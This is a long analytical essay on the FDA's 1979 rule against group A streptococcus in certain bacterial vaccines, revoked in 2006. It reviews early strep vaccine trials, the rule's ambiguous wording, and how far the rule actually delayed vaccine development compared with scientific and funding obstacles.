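# The FDA's 1979–2005 rule on group A strep vaccines as an example of regulatory overreach

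## The disease and the vaccine trials before 1979

In January 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a safety rule against group A strep bacteria in certain vaccines, and many accounts blame that rule for delaying a strep vaccine by a quarter of a century. The story entered arguments about artificial intelligence in 2022, when the researcher Katja Grace cited it as evidence that societies do slow valuable technologies for the sake of safety.

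Group A streptococcus (*Streptococcus pyogenes*), or strep A, is a bacterium that infects the human throat and skin. It usually causes strep throat, scarlet fever or the skin infection impetigo. Occasionally it gets into the blood or deep tissues, and about one in nine of these patients die. Most strep A deaths come later, from rheumatic heart disease, which is lasting damage to the heart valves. Two to three weeks after an infection, a small minority of patients develop rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that inflames the joints, often the heart and sometimes the brain. Severe or repeated attacks of rheumatic fever cause the valve damage (Wirth, Beaton and Steer, *Streptococcus Pyogenes and Acute Rheumatic Fever*, 2026).

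In the meta-analysis *Antibiotics for the primary prevention of acute rheumatic fever*, 63 of 3,238 untreated patients with suspected strep throat (2.0%) developed rheumatic fever, compared with 12 of 3,464 (0.35%) who got penicillin injections. Children outside epidemics may run a lower risk. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Rheumatic fever* gives 2% to 3% for untreated infections in a military epidemic but only 0.4% for children in a 1961 study. Susceptibility also runs in families. In *Recent Advances in the Rheumatic Fever and Rheumatic Heart Disease Continuum*, Rwebembera, Nascimento and colleagues (2022) estimate that only 3% to 6% of people in heavily exposed populations ever develop the disease. They take twin and genome studies as evidence of inherited risk, though relatives also share crowded houses.

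A 2005 publication estimated that strep A killed 517,000 people a year. According to the introduction of *Group A Streptococcus Adsorbed Vaccine*, a toxicity study in minipigs, that count covers rheumatic heart disease, kidney disease following strep A infection, and invasive infections. SAVAC's *Group A Streptococcus* (2025), an assessment by the Strep A Vaccine Global Consortium, gives a revised figure of 639,000 for 2019, including 467,000 deaths from rheumatic heart disease and 163,000 from invasive infection. Katharine Collins of the funder Coefficient Giving was probably rounding the same estimate when she wrote of more than 630,000 deaths a year in Global Health NOW's *A Vaccine for Strep A May Finally Be in Reach* in June 2026. The increase since 2005 comes from newer data on rheumatic heart disease, not from a worsening epidemic. The rheumatic heart disease figure is also the least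 certain. Wirth and colleagues put it at just over 350,000 deaths a year, which would bring the total back to about 520,000.

Most attempts at a vaccine have aimed at the M protein, a helical molecule that covers the surface of the bacterium and helps it evade white blood cells. The inner part of the protein is much the same in all strep A, but the outer tip varies widely, and microbiologists use it to sort the bacterium into types. There are now over 275, according to the science writer Eva Amsen in *How to Build a Strep A Vaccine*. Antibodies against the tip mark the bacterium for white blood cells to swallow, and *Type-Specific Streptococcal Antibody* (Denny, Perry and Wannamaker, 1957) already treated the link between these antibodies and immunity as established. The protection is long-lasting, and the microbiologist Rebecca Lancefield found such antibodies up to 32 years after an infection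 (Wang, Ma and colleagues, *Streptococcus pyogenes*, 2023). But it is largely type-specific. Antibodies against type 3 do little against type 18, so a child can have strep throat again and again from a different type each time, and there is little reason to expect a vaccine made from one type to protect against the others.

### The Boston trial, 1965–67

By the 1960s, physicians had been injecting people with strep A preparations for decades, mostly without success. *Protective Study with a Group A Streptococcal M Protein Vaccine* (Fox, Waldman and colleagues, 1973) describes a 1945 trial at a US naval base in which over 1,000 personnel received killed bacteria of types 17 and 19 but caught strep as often as everyone else. M protein extracts raised antibodies in some later trials, but they also caused local and general reactions severe enough to stop most of the projects.

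Benedict Massell's team at Harvard Medical School tried again with children at high risk. The team randomly picked 21 children to vaccinate from 106 healthy children who each had a brother or sister who had had rheumatic fever. To make the vaccine, the team extracted the M protein from type 3 bacteria with hot acid, partially purified it with an enzyme and dissolved it in the preservative thiomersal. The 21 children started vaccination in July 1965, and each of them got a weekly injection under the skin for 18 to 33 weeks. The team had to raise the doses gradually because the material provoked reactions. They observed the children for 30 months.

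*Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the vaccinated children later had 18 strep A throat infections, none of them type 3. After a type 18 infection, a nine-year-old girl developed a heart murmur and chorea, the jerky involuntary movements that rheumatic fever can cause when it affects the brain. An 11-year-old boy had fever, a painful shoulder, an arthritic knee and an inflamed heart with disturbed conduction. A six-year-old boy had fever and arthritis in both knees. Massell's team diagnosed definite rheumatic fever in the first two children and probable rheumatic fever in the third.

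The trial had no concurrent control group. When Massell and two co-authors published the cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1969, they used a historical comparison group of unvaccinated siblings of rheumatic fever patients, observed over 15 years. That group had five cases of rheumatic fever, reported against a denominator of 447. Secondary accounts disagree about what the 447 were. Amsen writes of 447 unvaccinated children, while Asturias and colleagues describe 447 episodes of strep A throat infection in an unspecified number of children. The second reading must be right, because Massell's team compared 5 in 447 with 3 in 18, and the 18 were infections. Comparing 3 of 21 with 5 of 447 therefore mixes a rate per child with a rate per infection.

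In vaccinated children, 3 of 18 infections (17%) led to rheumatic fever, compared with 5 of 447 (1.1%) in unvaccinated children, a fifteenfold difference. Massell's team reported a P value below 0.001. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts because it calculates probabilities exactly instead of approximating them, gives about 0.0024. Without the six-year-old, whose diagnosis was only probable, P rises to 0.027, and without one more child it rises to 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 4% to 41%.

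These P values also show only how often chance would produce so lopsided a split if the two sets of infections were otherwise interchangeable, and there are several reasons to doubt that they were. Penicillin cuts the risk of rheumatic fever about fivefold, so if the historical children got it more reliably than the vaccinated ones, treatment could explain a good part of the gap. The strains in circulation may also have differed, and some types cause rheumatic fever more readily than others. Epidemiologists have linked type 18, which infected the nine-year-old girl, to outbreaks.

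Family susceptibility alone cannot explain the difference, because the comparison children were also siblings of patients. But susceptibility varies between families, and two or three unusually vulnerable children among the 21 would be enough to produce this result. The exact test does not account for this, because it treats every infection as independent. Family susceptibility also makes the 17% figure unusable as an estimate for ordinary children.

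Massell's team chose 21 children at random out of 106, which left 85 unvaccinated siblings from the same roster, in the same years, exposed to much the same strains. Asturias and colleagues note that the team gave no data on rheumatic fever in those 85. This is the most frustrating gap in the study, because the team could have counted the siblings' rheumatic fever cases and throat infections, and with those counts the study would have come close to a randomised trial.

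Later readers have mostly been critical of the trial. As early as 1973, Fox and colleagues pointed out that the material was only partially purified and that the doses were roughly 100 times those in their own work with children. They counted two and possibly three cases, all following infections with types other than the one in the vaccine. Rwebembera and colleagues call the fear that vaccines predispose people to rheumatic fever "likely unfounded or overblown". *Recent Advances on the Prevention and Management of Rheumatic Heart Disease* instead presents cross-reaction between the vaccine and human tissue as the known cause of all three cases, though nobody has shown this.

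Massell suggested that the vaccine had sensitised the children, so that their next throat infection did more harm than it otherwise would have. Every case had followed a natural throat infection, the ordinary cause of rheumatic fever, and he did not think the injections had caused the disease directly. He asked for "extreme caution" in further human studies, which seems about right for a suspicious cluster with a poor comparison group. A fifteenfold gap is large to attribute to differences in penicillin use, and nobody could responsibly have tested the vaccine's role by giving it to another 21 children.

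### Purified M protein, 1969–78

Other researchers continued with a purer vaccine and much smaller doses. A Chicago group around Eugene Fox reported antibody responses in young recipients in *Primary Immunization of Infants and Children with Group A Streptococcal M Protein* (Wittner, Dorfman and colleagues, 1969). By 1973 the group had vaccinated over 150 adults and 90 infants and children against types 1, 3, 6 or 12. Three 50-microgram doses generally produced apparently protective antibodies in about three quarters of young children. The group largely avoided the bad reactions of earlier decades by first injecting a trace of M protein into the skin and excluding anyone who reacted to it.

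A vaccine can produce antibodies without protecting people, so Fox and colleagues tested protection with a challenge trial, a quick method in which volunteers are deliberately infected. The subjects were healthy inmates of a Florida state prison, men aged 21 to 35 with no history of heart or kidney disease and no existing antibodies against type 1. Nineteen men got three monthly injections of 90 micrograms of purified type 1 M protein, bound to an aluminium salt that strengthens the immune response. Nineteen others got the aluminium salt alone. Neither the men nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine. Between 30 and 50 days after the last injection, the researchers painted live type 1 bacteria onto each man's throat and tonsils. They watched him for up to six days before giving him penicillin, or gave it sooner if he was badly ill.

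Nine of the 19 men on placebo became clearly ill, with pus on the throat, swollen neck glands and a positive culture, compared with one of the 19 vaccinated men. That is an efficacy of 89% (one minus the ratio of 1 to 9), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (exact P about 0.008). But the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of about 20% to 98%, and four vaccinated men and five on placebo had mild signs that the researchers classed as questionable.

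The vaccinated man who fell ill had made the right antibodies, while another man with hardly any cleared the bacteria within a day. The vaccine also prevented illness better than it prevented infection. Eight vaccinated men and 13 on placebo carried the bacteria, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a concern for rheumatic fever, because a vaccine that prevents only the sore throat might leave the infection in place and remove the patient's reason to see a doctor.

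Further challenge trials continued until 1978. In some, the Chicago researchers gave the M protein as a nasal or throat spray. According to Amsen, the spray cut illness by a factor of two or three, less than the injections had. Across the whole series, Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023) report efficacy of up to 89% and no serious adverse events in vaccinated people in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*. The side effects in the Florida trial were swollen, tender arms in six men and a day of mild fever in four of them. Examinations three weeks after the penicillin found no lasting illness.

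This record is reassuring about fevers and sore arms, but it provides almost no evidence about rheumatic fever because the researchers treated infections with penicillin. They were right to do so, but penicillin prevents most of the cases that would have revealed a danger. If purified M protein did raise the risk fifteenfold, as the Boston figures imply, about 5% of treated infections would lead to rheumatic fever. A trial like Fox's, with eight infected men in the vaccinated group, would then have about a two-in-three chance of recording no cases.

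Testing in adults made a warning sign even less likely to appear. *Acute rheumatic fever in adults* (1975) described 53 patients in San Antonio, of whom only eight had any inflammation of the heart, and it was mild and temporary. The 90 vaccinated infants and children were closer to the population that mattered, but Fox and colleagues reported their antibody responses and skin reactions and gave no count of later infections or rheumatic fever. They acknowledged that the vaccine's safety still had to be properly tested in cautious clinical studies and, eventually, in field trials.

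### Antibodies that bind to heart tissue

The three cases in Boston were more worrying because laboratory work had already suggested how a strep A vaccine might do harm. In 1962 Kaplan and Meyeserian reported an immunological cross-reaction between strep A and human heart tissue, meaning that antibodies against the bacterium could also attach to the heart. Laboratories usually test for this by spreading serum over a thin slice of heart, rinsing it and adding a fluorescent dye that lights up wherever antibodies remain. If rheumatic fever comes from antibodies or immune cells that target strep A but also react to similar molecules in the heart, an idea known as molecular mimicry, then a vaccine containing the wrong piece of the bacterium could in principle prime the same reaction.

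Kaplan's cross-reacting material came with the M protein fraction of the cell wall, but it was unclear whether the material was part of the M protein or only attached to it. The distinction hardly matters for a crude extract, which gives the recipient both, but it is decisive for a purified vaccine.

Fox and a colleague ran two tests of whether M protein was responsible for the cross-reaction with heart muscle. They injected purified M protein into people and animals and found no antibodies against heart muscle afterwards. They also mixed M protein with serum from rheumatic fever patients, which does contain such antibodies. The antibodies would have dropped out of the serum if they had bound to the M protein, but they stayed in it. Zabriskie and Freimer had traced the cross-reacting substance to the membrane beneath the cell wall, which chemists can separate completely from the M protein.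 Fox was developing an M protein vaccine and had an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence available in the 1970s tended to support it.

The evidence has since become messier. Asturias and colleagues cite antibodies raised against a single type of M protein that also bind to myosin, a heart muscle protein, and Wang and colleagues describe close similarities between stretches of the two molecules. Other antibodies that bind to heart tissue recognise a carbohydrate in the strep A cell wall. None of this shows that the binding causes the disease, and there is no adequate animal model of rheumatic fever in which to test whether it does. Asturias and colleagues still regard the case against the M protein as unproven. Rwebembera and colleagues call molecular mimicry the most widely accepted hypothesis but list several rivals. The question is still open, so a regulator could not have settled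 it in 1979.

### What a careful regulator could have concluded

The evidence in 1979 justified keeping crude strep A extracts out of people. The Boston result may have been a fluke, but even a weak sign of harm was enough when nobody had shown that such extracts prevented anything and Americans had little to gain from taking the risk. Penicillin was cheap, and by the 1970s rheumatic fever in the United States had fallen to 0.6 cases a year per 100,000 people aged 5 to 19. The calculation would have been different in a country where the disease was common, but the FDA is responsible for American patients.

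Purified M protein warranted a different judgment. It had protected people in a blinded trial, the best laboratory evidence of the day mildly favoured it, and its effect on rheumatic fever was unknown. The obvious response was to ask for more data, and simple arithmetic shows how much a regulator could reasonably have requested. A controlled trial would need roughly 200 penicillin-treated infections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fifteenfold increase in risk. At SAVAC's pooled rate of 22 strep A sore throats per 100 child-years, that means following about 450 children in each group for two years. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take about 6,700 infections, or 30,000 child-years, per group.

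Regulators could reasonably have expected developers to rule out a repeat of what happened in Boston, in steps, starting with adults, but not to prove the vaccine perfectly safe before testing it in children. A rule against crude products fits this evidence well, unlike a halt to all human trials, which is how many researchers came to understand the 1979 rule.

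## What the 1979 rule said and why it was revoked

The FDA wrote the rule at the end of a long review of older licensed products. On 1 July 1972 the agency took over regulating biological products, which include vaccines, antitoxins and blood products, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The following year it set up a procedure to check the safety, effectiveness and labelling of everything licensed before the transfer. *Biological Products; Bacterial Vaccines and Related Biological Products; Implementation of Efficacy Review* (2000), a later FDA notice on the unfinished parts of the review, describes the procedure. Panels of outside experts sorted the products into categories. Category I was for products that were safe, effective and properly labelled, and Category II was for products that failed on any of these counts. If the data were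 insufficient to decide, a panel could recommend that a product stay on sale while its maker ran more studies (Category IIIA) or that it lose its licence (Category IIIB).

One of the six panels examined bacterial vaccines and antigens (substances that provoke an immune response) labelled "No U.S. Standard of Potency", meaning no official test of their strength existed. The FDA published the panel's report on 8 November 1977 and summarised it in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), the notice that removed the strep A rule. Most of the products were mixtures of bacteria. Hollister-Stier's Mixed Vaccine Respiratory, for example, contained chemically killed strep A, two other kinds of streptococcus, two kinds of staphylococcus and four further species. Manufacturers sold many of these products as treatments for colds, asthma, arthritis and uveitis, an inflammation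 inside the eye.

The panel put none of the products in Category I. Without a potency standard, nobody could establish whether a product contained the bacterial ingredients its maker claimed, or in what amounts. Makers had developed many of the products years before anyone knew which microbes caused which diseases. They could offer the panel only uncontrolled impressions from practice, with no clinical data on safety or effectiveness. Patients received repeated doses over long periods, and there was no sign that anyone had systematically monitored them for harm.

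The FDA agreed with the panel and offered manufacturers a hearing. Some did not ask for one, some asked but sent no data, and some gave up their licences. In October 1978 the agency revoked the licences of the rejected bacterial products, except for one staphylococcus preparation whose maker had supplied adequate data. In the final rule of 5 January 1979 the FDA put the few remaining products in Category IIIA, which let them stay on sale for the time being, and added a section on strep A to the Code of Federal Regulations.

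This sequence probably explains why the FDA needed a strep A rule. Revoking licences removed the products the panel had rejected, but some mixtures were staying on the market, and banning strep A as an ingredient was a simple way to remove it from them. These mixtures included "special mixtures" from Hollister-Stier that could contain only a fixed list of bacteria. That list matches the contents of Mixed Vaccine Respiratory, except that strep A is missing. The FDA did not state the connection in 2005, but it is hard to think of another reason for the difference.

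### The panel's findings on strep A

The panel reviewed attempts since the 1930s to immunise people against strep A. Participants in early studies had severe general reactions. The panel also cited the rheumatic fever cases in Massell's trial and the laboratory cross-reaction between strep A and heart tissue. It concluded that the uncontrolled use of strep A antigens in products with "No U.S. Standard of Potency" was an unacceptable risk.

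The panel did not extend this conclusion to the purified vaccines then in clinical research. It judged their safety profile to be quite different because infants and adults who received them had not developed antibodies against heart tissue. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the antibodies are a laboratory marker and not a count of rheumatic fever cases. Given the "carefully conducted controlled studies currently under way", the panel wrote, "one finds it difficult to justify the use of uncontrolled, poorly defined preparations". It added that the researchers had taken the cross-reaction seriously in designing those studies. According to the FDA, the panel made clear that it was not condemning purified or characterised antigens.

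So the panel used the clinical trials as an argument against the crude products, reasoning that there was little excuse for giving patients an undefined mixture while researchers were carefully testing something better. A rule that stopped the trials would have removed one of the panel's reasons for the rule.

The Boston evidence doesn't fit this division as well. Massell's vaccine was an experimental, partially purified extract, not one of the licensed mixtures. The panel could reasonably count his results against the mixtures, since whole killed bacteria contain at least as much unwanted material as an extract. But the most alarming evidence behind the rule came from a clinical trial, and a researcher who knew this could easily suppose that the FDA wanted to stop clinical trials.

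### Two readings of four sentences

Section 610.19, as reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Food and Drugs* (1996), is four sentences long. The FDA stated that strep A and its derivatives could provoke dangerous reactions in human tissue when present in bacterial vaccines or antigens with "No U.S. Standard of Potency", and that the available data showed them to be "unsafe as ingredients in products for human use". It prohibited them in such vaccines and antigens, and declared that any prohibited product in interstate commerce violated section 351 of the Public Health Service Act, under which the government licenses biological products.

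The rule can be read narrowly, as barring strep A only from the old, poorly defined products the panel had reviewed, or broadly, as barring strep A material from any vaccine for people and therefore barring trials as well. Several scientific papers on strep A vaccines adopt the broad reading and describe a ban on human research that began in 1979 and ended in 2005 or 2006. Grace also cited the rule as a ban of this kind.

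The only sentence that prohibits a particular ingredient supports the narrow reading, because it is limited to products with "No U.S. Standard of Potency". The FDA put the phrase in capitals and quotation marks, as one would a label. Manufacturers' licences also used it in product names, such as Hollister-Stier's "Polyvalent Bacterial Vaccines with No U.S. Standard of Potency". The section's heading, "Status of specific products", also supports the narrow reading.

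But the rule did not define the phrase, and its ordinary meaning is much wider than the label. In the same part of the code, "standards" means specifications and procedures that the regulations prescribe. The section immediately after the strep A rule lists official potency standards for products including cholera, pertussis and typhoid vaccines, but none for strep A. A new strep A vaccine would therefore literally be a bacterial vaccine with no US standard of potency. On this interpretation, a developer could never start, because the FDA would hardly write a potency standard for an untested vaccine, and nobody could test the vaccine until the standard existed. The agency is unlikely to have intended this, but a company deciding whether to fund a trial would have to consider what the text might forbid as well as what its drafters probably meant.

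Other wording in the rule makes the broad reading more tempting. "Derivatives" covers highly purified M protein as well as a crude extract, so the rule omits the panel's central distinction. The statement that strep A is unsafe "in products for human use" is also not clearly limited to old products. That statement is a finding, not a prohibition, but this might not have reassured a hospital ethics committee asked to approve a trial.

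The Code of Federal Regulations reproduces the text of a regulation but not the explanation the agency published with it, so anyone who looked up the rule in later years would not have found the panel's remarks on purified vaccines there. They would have seen only the rule's four sentences and a reference to the Federal Register of January 1979. The code's *General Biological Products Standards* (1998) still listed the rule nearly two decades later.

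The FDA's separate power over clinical trials is the best legal argument for the narrow reading. A developer who wants to test an unlicensed vaccine in Americans needs investigational permission, and the FDA decides whether the risks are acceptable for that product and stage of testing. An agency that already judges each trial has little need for a blanket ban, and if it had meant to give up its discretion over strep A, it would normally have said so. Section 610.19 does not mention investigational vaccines. But it does not exempt them either, and a cautious official could have treated the finding that strep A was "unsafe" as a reason to refuse permission. Still, human testing did resume before the rule was revoked. Infection Control Today reported results, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2004, from a vaccine aimed at multiple M types.

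### The revocation

Vaccine developers complained about the rule at public meetings. The FDA named one meeting, a strep A workshop sponsored by the NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in Bethesda, Maryland, on 29 and 30 March 2004. On 2 December 2005, the FDA published a direct final rule removing Section 610.19. A direct final rule is a quick procedure for changes that the agency expects nobody to oppose. It takes effect on a fixed date unless someone submits a significant objection, in which case the agency withdraws it and uses an ordinary proposal instead.

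The public had until 15 February 2006 to object. That April, the FDA reported in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2006) that it had received no significant adverse comments. The revocation took effect on 2 June 2006. Accounts that say the rule ended in 2005 use the date the revocation was published rather than the date it took effect.

The FDA gave two reasons for revoking the rule. The rule was "obsolete", because no licensed mixture of the old type still contained strep A and manufacturers could now purify and characterise strep A products. It was also a "perceived impediment" to the development of new vaccines. The agency accepted that people had taken the rule to cover experimental vaccines, but maintained that it "was never intended to apply" to adequately tested ones. It named no project that the rule had stopped and gave no estimate of any delay.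 On the agency's account, the revocation made no new trials lawful, because developers needed investigational permission both before and after June 2006. Saying that the FDA "lifted a ban" on human trials therefore assumes that the rule did cover experimental vaccines.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of this account. An agency facing complaints that it had obstructed a vaccine has an obvious interest in saying that everyone had misread its rule, and the FDA gave this explanation nearly 27 years after the rule was issued. The FDA also inferred what the rule "was meant" to cover from the panel's 1977 report, rather than citing a record of what its own staff had thought. It quoted nothing from the explanation published with the final rule in January 1979, which is the first place to look for a statement of scope. The panel only gave advice, and the FDA was responsible for the text of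 the regulation, including the loose sentence about products for human use.

The inference is still persuasive. The panel's remarks were printed in 1977, before the rule existed, and the FDA gave page numbers so that anyone could check them. In its 2000 notice, the agency confirmed that it had agreed with the panel's findings when it published them. That notice came four years before the Bethesda workshop and did not concern new strep A vaccines, so the FDA had no reason to slant its description of the January 1979 rule, which it presented simply as a classification of products with the old label. The special mixtures, with strep A missing from the list, are what one would expect if the narrow reading is correct.

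The FDA therefore very likely did not intend to ban trials of purified vaccines. But the officials who applied the rule in the 1980s and 1990s worked from the same four sentences as everyone else, and may have read them more broadly. The 2005 notice contains nothing about what they told developers who asked. If they rejected trials because of Section 610.19, the broad reading was the law in practice, whatever the drafters intended.

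### Aim, drafting and neglect

In 1979, the FDA was trying to remove a possibly dangerous ingredient from products that had no demonstrated benefit. Both the panel's findings and the clinical evidence supported that aim, so "overreach" is a poor description of it.

The drafting is much harder to defend. The panel had clearly distinguished crude from purified material, but the FDA left that distinction out of the regulation. One more sentence exempting vaccines tested under investigational permission would have removed the doubt. The omission may have seemed harmless when the panel's report was recent and researchers were still working on purified M protein.

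The FDA's longest-lasting failure was not correcting the text. The rule had most of its effect almost immediately, because once it was in force no product of the old type could lawfully contain strep A. After that, it served only to stop manufacturers from putting the ingredient back, which the FDA could have prevented through its licensing powers. The rule was therefore close to obsolete by the early 1980s. The agency had a good opportunity to notice this in May 2000, when it reviewed the January 1979 decisions to propose what should happen to Category IIIA products, but Section 610.19 stayed in the code for another six years.

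There is no sign that the FDA singled out strep A, since the whole review was slow. The FDA did not issue its final order on four leftover Category IIIA products, one of them from the same panel, until December 2010. But the FDA removed the strep A rule with a three-page notice that drew no serious objection, and a short public statement of what the rule covered would have been even easier. Developers could have pressed for such a statement sooner, since the panel's distinction was on the public record. The FDA was mainly responsible, because it had written the ambiguous text and only it could fix it.

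## How much the rule delayed a vaccine

The rule was in force for 27.4 years, and for about twenty of them nobody seems to have tested a strep A vaccine in people. The dates of the few trials that did take place only partly support the many accounts that blame the rule for this gap.

| Vaccine | When | Where, and under which regulator | Rule in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purified M protein (Chicago challenge trials) | Until 1978 | United States | Not yet |
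| Purified fragment of type 24 M protein | Results October 1979 | United States | Yes, by publication |
| Six-type vaccine | Recruitment October 1999 to February 2003 | United States, FDA | Yes |
| 26-type vaccine (StreptAvax), phase 1 | By 2004 | Canada, Health Canada | Yes |
| 26-type vaccine, phase 2 | 2004–05 | Canada, Health Canada | Yes |
| Conserved-peptide vaccine (MJ8VAX) | Results 2018 | Australia, a research ethics committee | No |
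| 30-type vaccine (StreptAnova) | 2015–20 | Canada, Health Canada | No |
| Conserved-peptide combination vaccines | 2022–25 | Canada, Health Canada | No |
| StreptInCor | Running, due to end in 2028 | Brazil | No |

The last result before the gap was good. In *Human immune response to immunization with a structurally defined polypeptide fragment*, Beachey, Stollerman and colleagues (1979) described 12 volunteers who received a purified piece of type 24 M protein. Ten made antibodies against type 24, and none made antibodies against heart tissue.

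Testing resumed in Baltimore on 5 October 1999, when Karen Kotloff's team at the University of Maryland began recruiting for a trial of a vaccine against six types of group A strep. Jim Dale of the University of Tennessee had invented the vaccine by joining fragments from the tips of six M proteins. The team gave 28 healthy adults three injections each and published the results in 2004 as *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Recombinant Multivalent Group A Streptococcal Vaccine*. The volunteers tolerated the vaccine well and made no antibodies against human tissue. The highest dose raised antibodies to all six types.

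Asturias and colleagues say the FDA regulated this trial. In June 1999, BioWorld reported the agency's permission under the headline "FDA approves initiation of clinical trial of strep vaccine". The trial had federal funding, according to the Sun Journal. Because the FDA allowed an American trial to start more than six years before the revocation took effect, the rule cannot have barred all human trials.

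Amsen suggests that Dale "sidestepped" the ban because his fragments were made in the laboratory, not taken from bacteria. It is unclear whether the rule's ban on "derivatives" covered such copies. If Amsen is right, the Baltimore trial shows only that the FDA allowed synthetic vaccines. But in that case, developers could have avoided the rule from the early 1980s, when chemists were already synthesising pieces of M protein.

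Dale's next vaccine covered 26 types. Health Canada oversaw both of its trials, which is unsurprising because the developer, ID Biomedical, was a Vancouver company. The second trial enrolled 90 adults, and the company had finished analysing their antibody responses by January 2005, according to Infection Control Today's *ID Biomedical Announces Immunogenicity Results from Phase II Trial of Streptavax* (2005).

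Three of the five trials that Asturias and colleagues list for 1990 to 2020 therefore took place before the revocation. Reviewers often misdate the trials or the ban. Asturias and colleagues place all five trials after the ban ended, Walkinshaw and colleagues place the six-type and 26-type trials between 2006 and 2016, and *A brief review on Group A Streptococcus pathogenesis and vaccine development* states that a ban on human development lasted until 2004. These errors make it look as though trials restarted because the FDA removed the rule.

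### Evidence that the rule held research back

The Baltimore trial shows what the FDA would permit in 1999, but the rule could have discouraged trials even if the FDA never refused one. If researchers believed that trials were illegal, they would not have applied, and there would be no rejected applications to find.

People in the field say the rule held back vaccine development. Developers told the FDA that it was an obstacle, Walkinshaw and colleagues write of its "lingering effects" after 2006, and Amsen reports that most funders and researchers stopped work. These accounts deserve some weight, since several of the people behind them have spent their careers on strep A vaccines. But they are retrospective, and none identifies a company that withdrew or a cancelled trial.

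The complaints at the Bethesda workshop in March 2004 are the most puzzling part of this testimony. By then the FDA had let the six-type trial run to completion, and Kotloff was on the programme to talk about trial design. The agenda for NIAID's *Workshop on the Prevention of Group A Streptococcal Diseases and their Sequelae* (2004) also included 70 minutes for "FDA considerations for vaccine development". Either the belief in a ban had persisted, or the developers meant something milder, perhaps that an official finding of danger made investors nervous.

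The National Academies' *The Prospects for Immunizing Against Streptococcus Group A* (1986) is the best contemporary evidence, and it supports both sides. It predicted that the first human studies of M protein peptides would begin "shortly". Planners were already preparing larger efficacy trials, possibly in India and Chile. Dale later told his university (UTHSC, 2004) that the six-type vaccine was the first tested in people in more than 25 years, which implies that those studies never took place. The rule is one possible cause of the delay in human testing, which lasted about thirteen years.

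But the appraisal also shows that specialists were planning human trials seven years into the supposed ban. Alan Bisno and Edwin Beachey, who drafted most of it, knew the field well, and Beachey had run the 1979 trial. They discussed toxic reactions and cross-reaction with heart tissue at length but did not mention the rule, so they very likely did not think it made their next experiment illegal.

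The most developed argument that the rule mattered comes from Josh Morrison, founder of 1Day Sooner, a group that represents volunteers in medical trials. In *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine* (2026), he accepts that the rule was narrow but argues that uncertainty about its limits was enough to suppress research. Manufacturers already doubt that a vaccine for a neglected disease will repay the cost of approval, and regulatory uncertainty makes the investment look even worse. The effect spreads beyond the United States because Americans account for more than 40% of the world pharmaceutical market.

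Suppose a hypothetical company must spend $100 million for a 10% chance of a product worth $1.1 billion. The expected return is $110 million, slightly more than the cost. If doubts about the FDA lower the chance to 9%, the expected return falls to $99 million and the company doesn't invest. If the product were worth $3 billion, the expected return at 9% would be $270 million, so the company would still invest.

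So a small ambiguity can change a decision about a product that is barely worth making. But any other small setback would change it too, and removing the ambiguity helps only if the product is otherwise worth making. Morrison is also arguing for changes to FDA law, and he gives no example of a funder whom the rule deterred.

He is less convincing about the rule's effects today. He counts the heart scans in strep A vaccine trials as one of them, but Asturias and colleagues attribute such checks to fears of an autoimmune reaction, and they report that no agency, including the FDA, has specific requirements for these vaccines. After the Boston cases, a careful investigator would want heart scans even without the rule.

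### Other reasons for the delay

Three years after the rule, researchers had a better reason to stop working on a vaccine. In 1982 Dale and Beachey injected three rabbits with highly purified type 5 M protein, and one developed antibodies against heart tissue. The National Academies described follow-up work that traced the reaction to the M protein itself, not a contaminant. This undermined the main reassurance of the 1970s, that purification would remove the danger.

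Researchers then had to find out which parts of the molecule protected people and which resembled heart tissue. By 1983 they had a 20-unit peptide from type 5 that protected against the bacterium in laboratory tests without producing heart antibodies in animals. Kotloff told Reuters Health, in *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial*, that this kind of work allowed human testing to resume. She did not credit any change at the FDA, which had not yet revoked the rule.

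The number of strep types was another obstacle. The vaccine in the Florida prison trial targeted only one type. The National Academies counted over 70 in 1986, and more than 275 are now known. A useful vaccine had to cover many types or target a part of the bacterium that they share, and neither kind was ready for people in 1979. Even StreptAnova, which contains fragments from 30 types, matches only 48% of strains worldwide and 28% in East Africa, according to the genomic analysis that Walkinshaw and colleagues cite. Its developers expect broader protection because some of the antibodies it induces also act against other types.

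Demand was weak in the countries that provide most vaccine revenue, because they had cheap penicillin and little rheumatic fever. Amsen cites a Center for Global Development estimate that high-income countries, with 16% of the world's people, provide 82% of vaccine revenue. Policymakers also underestimated the problem in poor countries. The National Academies put deaths from rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease in the developing world at a little over 50,000 a year, perhaps a seventh of the lower modern estimates.

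Strep A research is still short of money. Coefficient Giving estimates that it receives about $14 million a year, compared with $1.5 billion for HIV/AIDS. According to Amsen, early death and illness from strep A account for 17.4 million lost years of healthy life (disability-adjusted life years) annually, compared with 18.4 million from HIV/AIDS. Research funding is therefore about 80 cents for each year lost to strep A and $82 for each year lost to HIV/AIDS. The rule may have caused some of the shortfall, since a field with no trials attracts few researchers, but a rule about bacterial mixtures cannot plausibly explain a hundredfold difference.

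The FDA had no authority over trials in Brazil or Australia, so if its rule had been the main obstacle, one would expect researchers there to have continued. Some did laboratory work. An Australian group had published animal results on a conserved-peptide vaccine by 2003, and *Towards a Vaccine Against Rheumatic Fever* describes how Brazilian researchers screened 620 blood samples for the fragments that people's antibodies recognise. But the first foreign trial in Asturias and colleagues' list is the Canadian test of Dale's 26-type vaccine. The Australian vaccine's first human results appeared only in 2018, when *Evaluation of safety and immunogenicity of a group A streptococcus vaccine candidate* (Sekuloski, Batzloff and colleagues) reported on ten adults, two of whom had received a placebo.

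This is moderate evidence that the main obstacles were scientific and financial. It would be stronger if the FDA did not influence foreign research. But a company in São Paulo or Brisbane might also give up if it thought the American market was closed, and foreign regulators notice when the FDA calls an ingredient unsafe. Still, public institutes in countries with a lot of rheumatic fever had reasons to proceed without American sales, and none seems to have reached human trials.

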